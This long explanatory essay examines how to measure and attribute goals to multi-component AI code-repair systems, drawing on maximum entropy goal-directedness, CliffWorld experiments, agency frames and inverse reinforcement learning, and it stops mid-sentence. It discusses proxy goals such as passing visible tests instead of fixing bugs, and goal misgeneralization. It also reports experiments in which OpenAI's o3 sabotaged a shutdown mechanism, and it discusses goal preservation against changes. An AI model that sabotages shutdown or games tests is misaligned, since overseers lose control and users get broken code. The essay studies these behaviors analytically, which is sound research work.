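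Doubling all the utilities, or adding the same number to each, leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because such changes don't alter what an agent prefers. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 and put the utilities into the formula for choice probabilities would give different scores for the same goal. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log-probability of its moves would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2.

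Multiplying the objective by a negative number doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the objective of getting it. A repair system that reliably put bugs into working code would score as high for "the bug is fixed" as one that reliably removed them, because both results would be unlikely by accident. To tell them apart, we need to check whether the system does better or worse than random choices would. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the system does worse.

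The score is zero if the decisions can't affect the target. In *SelfHeal*, the controller returns the third version whatever the critic decides, so the critic's last verdict scores zero for any objective that concerns only the returned code, even if that verdict is always right.

### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right one, with a cliff along the row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than intended. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. They gave each policy two scores, one for this reward function and one for the best utility function they could find using a small neural network.

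In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but took a random action with probability ε. These are some of the results:

| ε | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the behavior becomes more random, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising, because the policy came from the real reward. The gap probably arises because random actions take the agent over the cliff as readily as they cause a harmless detour, while MEG's models predict that serious mistakes are rare. A model that gives the good moves a high probability would therefore give the falls far too low a probability. A fitted utility function can partly avoid this by penalizing falls less. So a low score for the intended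 objective doesn't prove that a system pursues another one, since the system's errors may not follow the pattern that MEG assumes.

The other experiment used only optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
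| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

For the real reward, the score drops by about half, although it rises slightly at the end. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. Likewise, an executor with four possible programs and a success rate of 80% scores 0.19 if two of the programs are correct and 0.67 if only one is.

The score for the best utility function stays high because the agent keeps heading for the nearest goal squares. The narrower objective "reach the nearest squares" predicts its path better than "reach any goal square". Similarly, if a repair system always made the smallest correct change, "the bug is fixed with the smallest change" would predict its choices better than "the bug is fixed". This raises the objection by Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that we can always make a goal more specific.

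In the row for one goal square, the neural network scored only 34.3, though a perfect search through utility functions that include the real reward would score at least 37.8. Training can get stuck on a mediocre utility function, so the method guarantees only a lower bound. Even a perfect search wouldn't identify the objective, because many objectives can fit the same behavior equally well.

### Choices made by several components

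The decision variables can be any set of choices, so they may belong to several components. For a repair system, we could include the planner's choice of a plan, the executor's choice of code and the critic's verdict, and score them all against one utility function.

Suppose the planner can put a fix in either of two functions, and either works if the executor follows the plan. The planner always chooses the first function and the executor always follows. For the objective "the bug is fixed", the joint score is 0.69 out of a possible 1.39. All of it comes from the executor, because the objective doesn't favor either function. If a later critic approved only fixes in the first function, the objective "the critic approves" would explain both choices and score 1.39.

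Jørgensen and colleagues point out that MEG and similar measures don't formally deal with groups whose members have different actions, observations and incentives. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the difficulty with two mice that move at the same time, each taking the other's decision into account. Because the decisions depend on each other, the probabilities can't be split into one factor per decision, which MEG requires. This is less of a problem for planners, executors and critics that take turns, because we can treat each round's choices as separate variables that depend only on earlier ones. We also don't need to assume that the components share an objective, because we can score their choices as if one agent had made them all, and a low score will count against a shared objective.

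This invented example, which is not from MacDermott and colleagues, shows how much the measurement depends on the target variables. A router assigns 80% of tasks to an executor that always produces outcome A and 20% to another that always produces outcome B. The decision variable is the choice between A and B, and it depends on which executor receives the task.

If the utility function concerns only the outcome, it can't explain why the system produces A on one route and B on the other. The best model predicts A with probability 0.8 on every task, which gives a score of 0.19. The system therefore looks the same as the half-hearted mouse, although each executor always makes the same choice.

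If the target also includes the route, a utility function can give 1 to A on the first route and to B on the second, and 0 to everything else. This function predicts every choice and gets the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agents that follow instructions. An agent that fetches whatever its user requests seems to have no stable preference between objects unless the target includes the request.

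The full score doesn't show whether the system has one objective, because the system scores 0.69 whether the router sends each task to the executor that suits it or assigns tasks at random. In the first case, "give each task the appropriate outcome" may be a useful description of the whole system. In the second, the utility function only restates that the two executors behave differently. To tell the cases apart, we could swap the executors and see whether the router adjusts its assignments so that each task still gets the same outcome.

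The result also changes if we count the router's assignment as one of the system's decisions. The maximum score is then 1.39. The score stays at 0.19 if the target includes only the outcome, because an objective about outcomes gives no reason to choose one route over another. If the target also includes the route, the score can come as close as we like to 0.89, with 0.69 from the executors' choices and 0.19 from the router's (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

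### When the situation changes

If the mix of tasks then reverses, so that the router sends 20% to the first executor and 80% to the second, the objective that includes the route still predicts every choice. The model fitted to outcomes alone still predicts A with probability 0.8, but A now occurs only 20% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.2 × ln 0.8 + 0.8 × ln 0.2 = −1.33, which is 0.64 nats per decision worse than guessing.

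Recalculating MEG on the new data would hide this failure. The score for the old utility function would still be 0.19, because we would fit a new, negative β, which models the system as avoiding A. To test an attributed objective in a new situation, we have to keep the fitted model, including its β, and measure how well it predicts the system's choices.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures prediction only on the distribution of situations where the system was observed. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that applying MEG to situations changed by interventions might help, but leave this to future work.

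*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally describes the most dangerous kind of change, in which a true goal and a substitute for it call for the same behavior in nearly all training situations but different behavior in nearly all situations after deployment.

Suppose a repair system always follows the visible tests. Each repair is a choice between two versions of the code, and in 2% of repairs a test contradicts the bug report. The objective "the visible tests pass" predicts every choice and scores 0.69 nats per decision above guessing. "The bug is fixed" predicts 98% of the choices and scores 0.60. If the share of contradictory tests then rises to 90%, the model fitted to "the bug is fixed" does 2.83 nats per decision worse than guessing, while the other model still scores 0.69. The few cases where the two objectives predict different choices can therefore matter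 more than a high average score, and we should look at them separately.

Knowing a system's objective may not be enough to predict its behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied agents that maximize a known utility and have correct beliefs about the effects of their actions in the environment where we observe them. They showed that observing such an agent often only narrows down what it will do in other environments.

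Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, whose outcome depends partly on the patient's blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both agree perfectly with all earlier observations. In one model, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these new patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. An AI whose objective is the best outcome would choose different treatments depending on which model it had learned, and we can't tell from its past choices which one that is.

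A wrong prediction doesn't always refute the attributed objective. If a software library changes and a repair system then breaks a program that uses it, the system may still aim at a working program but have false beliefs about the new library. To keep the objective testable, we should specify, before we see the result, what each component knows about the change.

### An approved patch between the system and its user

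A repair system usually affects its user through the approved patch. A user who wants a program that still works next week depends on this patch, so we might ask whether the system is directed at the patch or at the working program. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome T, such as a working program, only through an intermediate variable S, such as the patch, then its MEG for S is at least as high as its MEG for T. The precise condition is that once we know S, the decisions provide no further information about T.

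The proof converts any utility function over the later outcome into one over the intermediate. Each value s of the intermediate gets the average utility of the outcomes that follow it:

U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) × U_T(t), summed over all outcomes t.

Suppose the user's program keeps working 90% of the time after a correct patch and 20% of the time after a wrong one. If a working program has a utility of 1 and a broken one 0, the matching utility function over patches gives a correct patch 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. These chances don't depend on how the system chose the patch, so every policy has the same expected utility under both functions. The two functions therefore generate the same most random policies and the same score. But another utility function over patches may predict the system's choices better, so the score for the intermediate (the patch) can be higher than the score for the program,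 but never lower.

If a system can choose among four patches, two of them correct, and always returns the shorter correct one, the objective "the program works next week" scores 0.69, because it doesn't distinguish between the correct patches. A utility function that favors the shorter correct patch scores higher, at 1.39.

MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediates pseudo-terminal goals, because a means to an end looks just like something the agent pursues for its own sake. A system directed at the state of the program next week must already look directed at the patch it returns today, so we don't have to wait for distant consequences. But a high score for the patch can't show that the system would keep producing it if the patch no longer helped the user.

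The theorem applies only if the intermediate, S, is chosen carefully. The same patch can be right for one bug report and wrong for another, so S has to include the report as well as the patch. The critic's approval can't serve as S by itself. If a quarter of the approved patches are wrong, the executor's choices still affect whether the program works, even once we know that the critic has approved. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the system is at least as directed at approval as at a working program. It also doesn't apply if the system can reach the later outcome other than through S, for example if that outcome is the user's satisfaction and the system can send a reassuring message along with the patch.

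To test whether the system's objective is a working program or a certain kind of patch, we could change which patches work. Suppose the user moves to an older version of the programming language, where patches that used to be correct now crash, and the system receives this information. If it starts writing patches that work in the older version, the objective of a working program predicts the change. If it keeps writing the old kind of patch, either its objective was closer to producing that kind of patch, or the information never reached the component that needed it.

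In the extreme case, the intermediate is the system's own output. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same input gets the maximum score for some utility function over inputs and outputs, like the bottle cap in Hubinger and colleagues' example. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's directedness toward the text it writes. The target should be something the text brings about, such as whether a program runs.

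### Components with different information

Under MEG's definition, each decision can depend on different information, but MacDermott and colleagues provide algorithms only for Markov decision processes, where every decision can use the full current state of the environment. A component usually can't use the full state. For example, a critic may receive only one of the two files that an executor has changed.

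Suppose the first file is always correct and the second is correct in 80% of cases. The critic sees only the first file and always approves. We score it on the objective of approving repairs when both files are correct and rejecting all others. An algorithm that assumes the critic sees both files predicts a rejection in the 20% of cases where the second file is wrong. Since the critic never rejects anything, its score is 0.19.

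However, when the critic sees only the first file, its best option is to approve every repair, because approval is right 80% of the time. A calculation that accounts for only the information the critic actually has therefore gives it the full score of 0.69. The lower figure would suggest that the critic is only weakly pursuing the objective, when the actual problem is a missing file.

Giving the critic the second file would test this. If its objective is to approve only correct repairs, it should start rejecting the 20% that contain an error, but if it approves everything out of habit, it will keep approving them all. Both kinds of critic score 0.69 before the change, so we can't tell them apart by that score alone.

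Correcting the algorithm for a whole team is harder than for one critic. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) explains that agents can't follow a rule that maps states to actions if they can't observe the state. A single agent can use its beliefs about the state instead, but calculating a team's joint belief requires everyone's actions and observations, and there may be no member who has them all. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) distinguishes this from cases where the members' combined observations would reveal the whole state, even though no single member sees all of it.

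A controller can reduce the problem by passing the complete history to every component. The full-state algorithms then become a better approximation, though the history may still omit facts about the environment. If the controller passes on only summaries, we need to model what each component received before we can measure how well an objective explains its choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists full observability among the strong assumptions under which behavioral experiments could identify an agent's goal.

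MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running different policies in the environment, so a log of past repairs isn't enough. A developer with a sealed test environment can do this, but there are far too many possible programs to score each one separately. Grouping the programs makes the calculation feasible. For a test that contradicts the bug report, the options could be "follows the report", "follows the test" and "does neither". Grouping also affects the score, because guessing among three options succeeds far more often than guessing among all possible programs.

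## Which parts count as the system, and which outcomes its objective concerns

Before collecting evidence about what a system pursues, an observer has to decide which parts belong to the system and which outcomes its objective may concern. Computing a MEG score, for example, requires a list of the decisions and target variables. A system with several components allows many such choices, and different choices lead to different objectives. Some researchers conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

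### The critic inside or outside the system

The critic's approval can count as an outcome if the system is only the planner and the executor, but not if the system includes the critic. Suppose the critic approves code exactly when it passes the visible tests, and every past run returned code that passed them. "Get the critic's approval" then explains the choices of the planner and the executor, and "make the visible tests pass" explains what all three components return. Both objectives fit every past run, and they don't contradict each other because the first describes only the planner and the executor, while the second describes all three components together.

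The two ascriptions lead to different predictions once a developer installs a new critic that judges code by the bug report and explains its rejections. Suppose a visible test then contradicts the report. If the planner and the executor aim at the critic's approval, their first version may still satisfy the wrong test, because the new critic hasn't given feedback yet, but they will then revise the code until it follows the report. If the system keeps the objective of passing the visible tests, the code will keep satisfying the wrong test until the rounds run out. An observer could consistently refuse to carry that objective over, on the grounds that a new critic makes a new system, but this would leave the developer without a prediction.

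The system's boundary determines which events count as outcomes, and so which objectives are candidates, but it doesn't determine which of those objectives the system has. Even if the critic is outside the boundary, the planner and the executor may aim at passing tests and ignore the critic's verdict.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) presents a formal version of this problem in reinforcement learning. A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the screen image before its neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. The program behaves the same either way, but the choice generally changes its optimal value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable from each situation.

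Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The learner can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If we count the step that merges the two situations as outside the learner, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. If we count that step as part of the learner, the prediction is wrong in both situations. A standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under the first boundary and only −0.5 under the second, although the learner has only one action and so can't lose reward by choosing badly. Jiang fixed this by restating the theorem using only the learner's predictions on data collected in the ordinary way, which are the same wherever we draw the boundary. For a repair system, the returned code is data of this kind.

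### The user's instruction

The user's instruction can also be treated either as something the system observes or as part of the system. If the system observes it, a single objective, "do as told", can cover every run. If it's part of the system, as a prompt is, each run has its own objective, such as repairing a palindrome checker in one run and speeding up a database in the next.

The objective "do as told" and a list of past objectives both fit the system's finished runs, but only "do as told" lets us predict what the system will do when a user makes a request that nobody has made before. To make that prediction from the list, we would have to add a rule that turns instructions into objectives, and that rule is the same as "do as told".

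A change of instruction during a run is a better test. Suppose the user writes after the third round that capitals should count after all. A system whose objective is to do as told would switch, while one whose objective was fixed at the start would go on ignoring capitals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss a stronger form of the second pattern, which they call goal preservation, where a system resists changes to its goal because it foresees that a changed goal would leave the current one unfulfilled.

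An objective can refer to the system itself. An AI trained to be helpful may aim for the user to get help, or may aim to be the one who helps. In ordinary runs, the system would do the same work under either objective. If another program has already fixed a user's bug, only the second objective gives the system a reason to fix it again. To state the second objective, we have to know which components and copies count as "the one who helps".

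A still wider boundary includes the user. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, argue that the character someone talks to in a chatbot exists in the conversation rather than in the model. They compare it to a Dungeons & Dragons character, which the players create together. They count it as a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because attributing beliefs and desires to it makes the conversation easier to predict. If we drew the boundary of a repair system this way, the user's instruction would become a message inside the system, and the objective would have to concern what the user and the components produce together. This makes sense when the user answers questions and revises the request throughout, but adds little when the user sends a single bug report and waits.

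### One run, one conversation or every run

Ascribing an objective also means specifying how long it lasts. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), an AI agent can hold goals in the model's weights, its current context or an external memory. A goal in the context normally disappears when the conversation ends. A goal in a memory file can persist through later runs and even a change of model, although the new model may use the file differently. A goal in the weights can affect every run of that model.

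Philosophers disagree about which of these units, if any, has beliefs and desires. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) distinguish the model, the hardware running it, the model as it takes part in one conversation, and a "thread", which is a conversation that may pass from one model to another. They report an argument by Goldstein and Lederman that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts a whole model's behavior well, because that behavior varies so much across contexts. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favors the thread.

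Beckmann and Butlin prefer to draw the boundary around the model in one conversation. They point out that at each step a language model both rereads the transcript and retrieves internal results from earlier steps. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction that follows the 101st word fragment can draw on 64,000 such links to earlier steps. This argument suggests a narrow boundary for planners and executors if the controller gives each its own prompt and passes only text between them, because they then share none of these links. But a group can be predictable as a unit even when its members exchange only text, so the argument bears more on where a mind might be than on which objective predicts the returned code.

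There is some evidence against attributing an objective to a model without considering the code around it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that agents reliably kept an assigned identity while the surrounding system anchored it. Without that anchor, the earlier conversation could sustain or undermine the identity, even when its description was still in the context.

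Predictions about how a system will repair bugs depend on the period its objective covers. If the objective is only to fix today's bug, a quick patch that will cause trouble next month is as good as a lasting one, but the lasting patch is better if the objective is a program that works all year. The objective "fix as many reported bugs as possible this year" covers the same period, but it also gives the system a reason to leave faults in the code that can be reported and fixed later. The repairs a system makes in one day may be consistent with all three objectives.

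Arbel and colleagues apply the question to shutdown. If all runs of a model share one objective, ending a single conversation does little to stop the model from pursuing it, because the other runs continue, whereas if each conversation has its own objective, ending the conversation stops the pursuit completely. They cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt stated that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, resistance increased in all the models that had already shown it. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' concern extends to their copies. But the added statement also draws attention to the shutdown and makes it sound more dramatic, which may be why resistance increased.

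### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices like these affect every claim about agency. It starts from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behavior to reach that goal. Judging whether a system meets each of these four conditions requires a prior commitment, and the paper calls the four commitments together a reference frame.

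What counts as part of a system can depend on the activity. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding can belong either to the person or to the surroundings.

The source of an action depends on which causes we include in the system. If the planner is outside the system, an executor that only carries out a plan is like a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, which isn't the source of its own fall. If the planner is inside, the action starts within the system, as a bird's wingbeats start within the bird.

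Goals need a principle that excludes trivial ones, such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A system with one fixed rule for turning bug reports into code adapts if producing different code for different reports is enough, but not if adapting requires changing the rule.

Because an agent must meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

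The examples show that someone has to make these choices, but not that all choices are equally good. A train's speed is also relative to a reference frame, yet a passenger can be wrong about its speed relative to the ground. Likewise, once we specify the components, the outcomes and the period, it is a matter of fact whether "the visible tests pass" predicts the returned code. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly holds that statements about agency are always relative to a description, but that once the description is fixed, a system counts as an agent only if its actions make stable differences to what happens. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could select frames by how well they predict or explain.

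### Missing cheese, black holes and stones

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. Several of their examples are variations on the mouse example that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain MEG.

In one variation of the mouse example, there is no cheese, so every path is equally good for getting it and wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes any agent count as directed toward anything it can't influence. MEG avoids this result because it gives such objectives a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest score possible in that situation, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be goal-directed even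 when there is no evidence of it. To learn more, we would have to test the mouse with cheese present.

Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the verdict depends on what we mean by "affecting" the outcome. MEG can be computed without settling this. Every policy leads to the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is to choose uniformly at random, and the score is zero. If the outcomes also include the time of the fall, a mouse that always takes the longer route can get a positive score, which measures goal-directedness towards when the mouse falls as well as whether it does.

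Their cheese-craving stone, which can't move, gets a misleading score if we credit it with options it doesn't have. Suppose we give it three: moving toward the cheese, moving away and staying put. The stone always stays put. Staying put and moving away are equally bad ways to get cheese, so a model of a cheese-avoider gives each a probability of one half. This model predicts the stone better than guessing among three options does, so the stone scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = 0.41 nats, as if it were avoiding cheese. If we list only what the stone can do, it has one option and scores zero.

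The same mistake is possible with an executor that never edits a certain file. It may be avoiding the file, or it may lack permission to change it. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that researchers could in theory deal with such cases by measuring capabilities separately, then asking what a system with those capabilities would do if it pursued the goal.

### Coarse and fine goals

It is harder to decide how specific a goal is, which is the problem of granularity. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any piece? Would mozzarella do? Does it want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later? Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with the same conditions plus another. If the system has always met the extra condition, its past behavior is consistent with both goals.

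When we can list the conditions an objective might include, we may need far fewer experiments than there are possible objectives. Suppose all past repairs share ten features besides being correct, such as being short and adding no new library. Each feature may or may not matter to the objective, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates. To test one feature, we can offer the system two correct patches that differ only in that feature and repeat the choice often enough to rule out chance. Ten such comparisons are enough if the features don't interact.

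Running more experiments does not cover features that nobody has thought of. The description of an outcome can also be vague. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would count as obtaining it, and we could ask whether closing a bug report as "unable to reproduce" counts as fixing the bug. Defining the outcome by a check that someone can carry out, such as running the program on specified inputs, makes the claim testable but narrower than "the bug is fixed".

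### Two mice that respond to each other

In an example of a system with several decision-makers, one mouse sees another move away from the cheese and can't tell whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To calculate what each mouse should do, we have to assume either that they cooperate or that they compete, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Taking turns only partly helps, because the mouse that moves second still needs to know the rule behind the first one's move. Similarly, in a repair system, which code the executor should write to get approval depends on how the critic will judge it.

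If we score the moves as if one agent had made them, we don't have to work out what each mouse believes about the other, but we assume that the mice pool what they smell, which may be false. If the joint objective then predicts their moves badly, the mice may lack information or have conflicting aims, and letting them share their information would help to show which. If the calculation takes too much computing, we may have to approximate, but that doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion.

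Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to infer the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. The experiment is limited evidence for this, since it tested only classifiers that received raw weights. A method that also examined how the networks respond to inputs might have succeeded.

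### What remains of the objection

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that "what does this system pursue?" has no single answer until someone specifies the parts, the outcomes and the period. Two observers who draw the system's boundaries differently can both be correct. An observer's list of outcomes may also omit the one that matters, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can be misleadingly low when it does. But a claim that specifies the parts, outcomes and period can still be wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures like MEG as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

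We can also compare frames if they make predictions about the same thing. Suppose two observers predict whether the code will follow the bug report or the wrong test after the critic is replaced. One puts the critic outside the system and gives the report a 90% chance and the test 10%. The other puts the critic inside and gives the reverse probabilities. If the code follows the report in 85 of 100 runs, the first observer's predictions are better by 0.7 × ln 9 = 1.54 nats per run.

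Arbel and colleagues suggest another way to find a boundary. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. It should treat them as one and punish both if each is satisfied whenever either succeeds. The boundary should therefore follow shared goals. Inferring a goal already requires a boundary, but we can get around this circularity by trying several boundaries and keeping the one that predicts best. For a planner and an executor, we could penalize only the executor when a certain plan is used, tell the planner, and see whether it chooses another plan.

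Observers have to decide which parts count as the system, and which outcomes its objective concerns, before they see the result. Otherwise, someone whose prediction fails after the critic is replaced can always reply that the new critic made it a different system.

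## Inverse reinforcement learning: many objectives fit the same behavior

After settling the parts, the outcomes and the period, an observer still has to find the objective. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy and searches for the reward function it optimizes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system optimizes. They ran into a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions fits any given behavior.

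### Rewards that explain everything

IRL usually describes the environment by its states, the actions available, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward loses value by the factor γ with each step of delay. Suppose a system takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ the same table for some other action a, and R the list of rewards for each state. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell proved that the behavior is optimal exactly when, for every other action a and in every state,

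(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward from that state on if the system keeps acting as before. So the condition requires the system's own action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any alternative action leads to.

A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, always meets this condition, because all states are then worth the same. To get a more informative reward function, Ng and Russell preferred those that make the system's action better than the next best one by as much as possible, and those with small rewards, ideally zero in most states. These preferences select one reward function from the set, but the behavior fits the others equally well.

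This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy a repair system. In their 2004 work on apprenticeship learning, Abbeel and Ng couldn't guarantee that their algorithm would find an expert's true reward function, but they showed that the resulting policy performs as well as the expert under that unknown reward. That result isn't enough to forecast what the repair system will do with a different critic.

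### Potential shaping

A less obvious ambiguity comes from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Entering a state with a high potential now adds a bonus to the reward, and leaving it subtracts the same amount. If the final state has a potential of zero, these amounts cancel along any path, leaving only a term for the potential of the starting state. That term is the same for every path, so the ranking of paths doesn't change.

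For example, a repair system can apply a makeshift patch at once, or first reproduce the bug and then repair it properly. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 5 once the system has reproduced the bug and 0 otherwise.

| | Reward R₁ | Reward R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the bug | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Then repairing it properly | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Total for the careful route | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
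| Makeshift patch at once | 6 | 6 |

Reproducing a bug has no value of its own under R₁ but is worth nearly as much as the repair under R₂. The careful route scores higher under both, 9 to 6, so we can't tell from the system's choices whether it values reproducing bugs for its own sake.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, unless we know more about the environment, shaping and the rescaling familiar from utility theory are the only changes to the rewards guaranteed to preserve the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where we know certain things about the transitions.

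### Which ambiguities matter in a new environment

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible under the usual assumptions about behavior. If the system is noisy in one of two standard ways, the candidates differ only by potential shaping and by a change I'll call redistribution, which leaves the expected reward of every action unchanged. These candidates rank all policies identically in the environment where we observed the system, so the choice among them makes no difference there. Perfectly optimal behavior reveals less. It identifies the best policies but usually not the ranking of the others, because a system that makes no mistakes gives us no evidence about which mistakes would be worse under its reward function.

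As an example of redistribution, suppose a repair that uses a certain library works 80% of the time and crashes 20% of the time, while a repair without the library always earns a reward of 6. One reward function gives 10 for a working program and 0 for a crash, an average of 8. Another gives 5 for a working program and 20 for a crash, which also averages 8. A system with either reward function would use the library. If a new release crashes 60% of the time, the averages become 4 and 14, and only a system with the first reward function would stop using it. If an event never happens, redistribution can change its reward by any amount.

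Two reward functions that differ only by shaping can lead to different choices when the discount factor changes. A discount factor can stand for the chance that a run continues after each step. If that chance falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the careful route in the table is worth 5 under R₁ and 7 under R₂, while the makeshift patch is worth 6. An optimal agent would then choose the patch under R₁ and the careful route under R₂.

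| Change to the reward function | Same environment | New transition probabilities | New discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can alter the prediction |
| Redistribution | Harmless | Can alter the prediction | Harmless |

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which behavior is best if the number of steps is fixed. But if the critic can end the loop early, an extra point per round favors longer loops.

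A small change in the environment can cause a large error. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that candidates that agree perfectly in the old environment can be at distance 1 in a new one, even if the transition probabilities differ in a single state or the discount is only slightly different.

For an executor, the critic is part of the environment, so a reward function inferred alongside one critic comes with no guarantee for another.

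However, the guarantee fails in the worst case, which includes rewards that nobody would propose, such as 20 points for a crash. If we consider only a few plausible objectives, like fixing the bug or passing the visible tests, most of the problem disappears. But we are assuming that restriction, not inferring it from the system's behavior. Evidence from several environments can also help, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge in discussing earlier work.

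### Errors that are not random

Real behavior is rarely optimal, so most IRL algorithms allow for mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced an influential method developed for noisy, imperfect data on drivers' routes. Like MEG, such methods usually treat mistakes as random, and mistakes that lose more reward as rarer. The parameter β measures how reliably the system chooses the better action. With β = 1, a system choosing between actions with total rewards of 9 and 6 picks the worse one about 5% of the time. If the rewards differ by only 1, it does so about 27% of the time.

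*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that such models are wrong in most applications. Skalse and Abate found that the noisy model still identifies the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the best actions are exactly the ones the system takes most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if everything in the model is right except possibly the value of β. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

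Systems with several components often break the condition about the most frequent action. Suppose a user asks a repair system not to change a function's name or inputs, but the controller shortens long histories and its summaries omit this instruction. The executor obeys in 80 repairs with short histories and changes the name or inputs in 20 repairs with long ones. If an observer assumes that the system wants to follow the instruction but errs at random 20% of the time, the log-probability of this record is 80 × ln 0.8 + 20 × ln 0.2 = −50 nats. A second observer assumes that the system prefers to keep names and inputs when histories are short and to change them when histories are long. This preference is absurd, but it predicts all 100 cases, so the log-probability is 0. A penalty for complicated preferences would have to exceed 72 bits to reverse the result. Yet if the developer makes the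 summaries include the instruction, the executor will almost certainly obey it after long histories too, contrary to what the absurd preference predicts.

A round limit distorts the inference in another way. Take the executor that is right half of the time and the critic that accepts 90% of its correct versions and 30% of its wrong ones, but let the controller return the latest version regardless when the rounds run out. With β = 1, the noisy model infers the value of correct code over wrong code from the logarithm of the odds:

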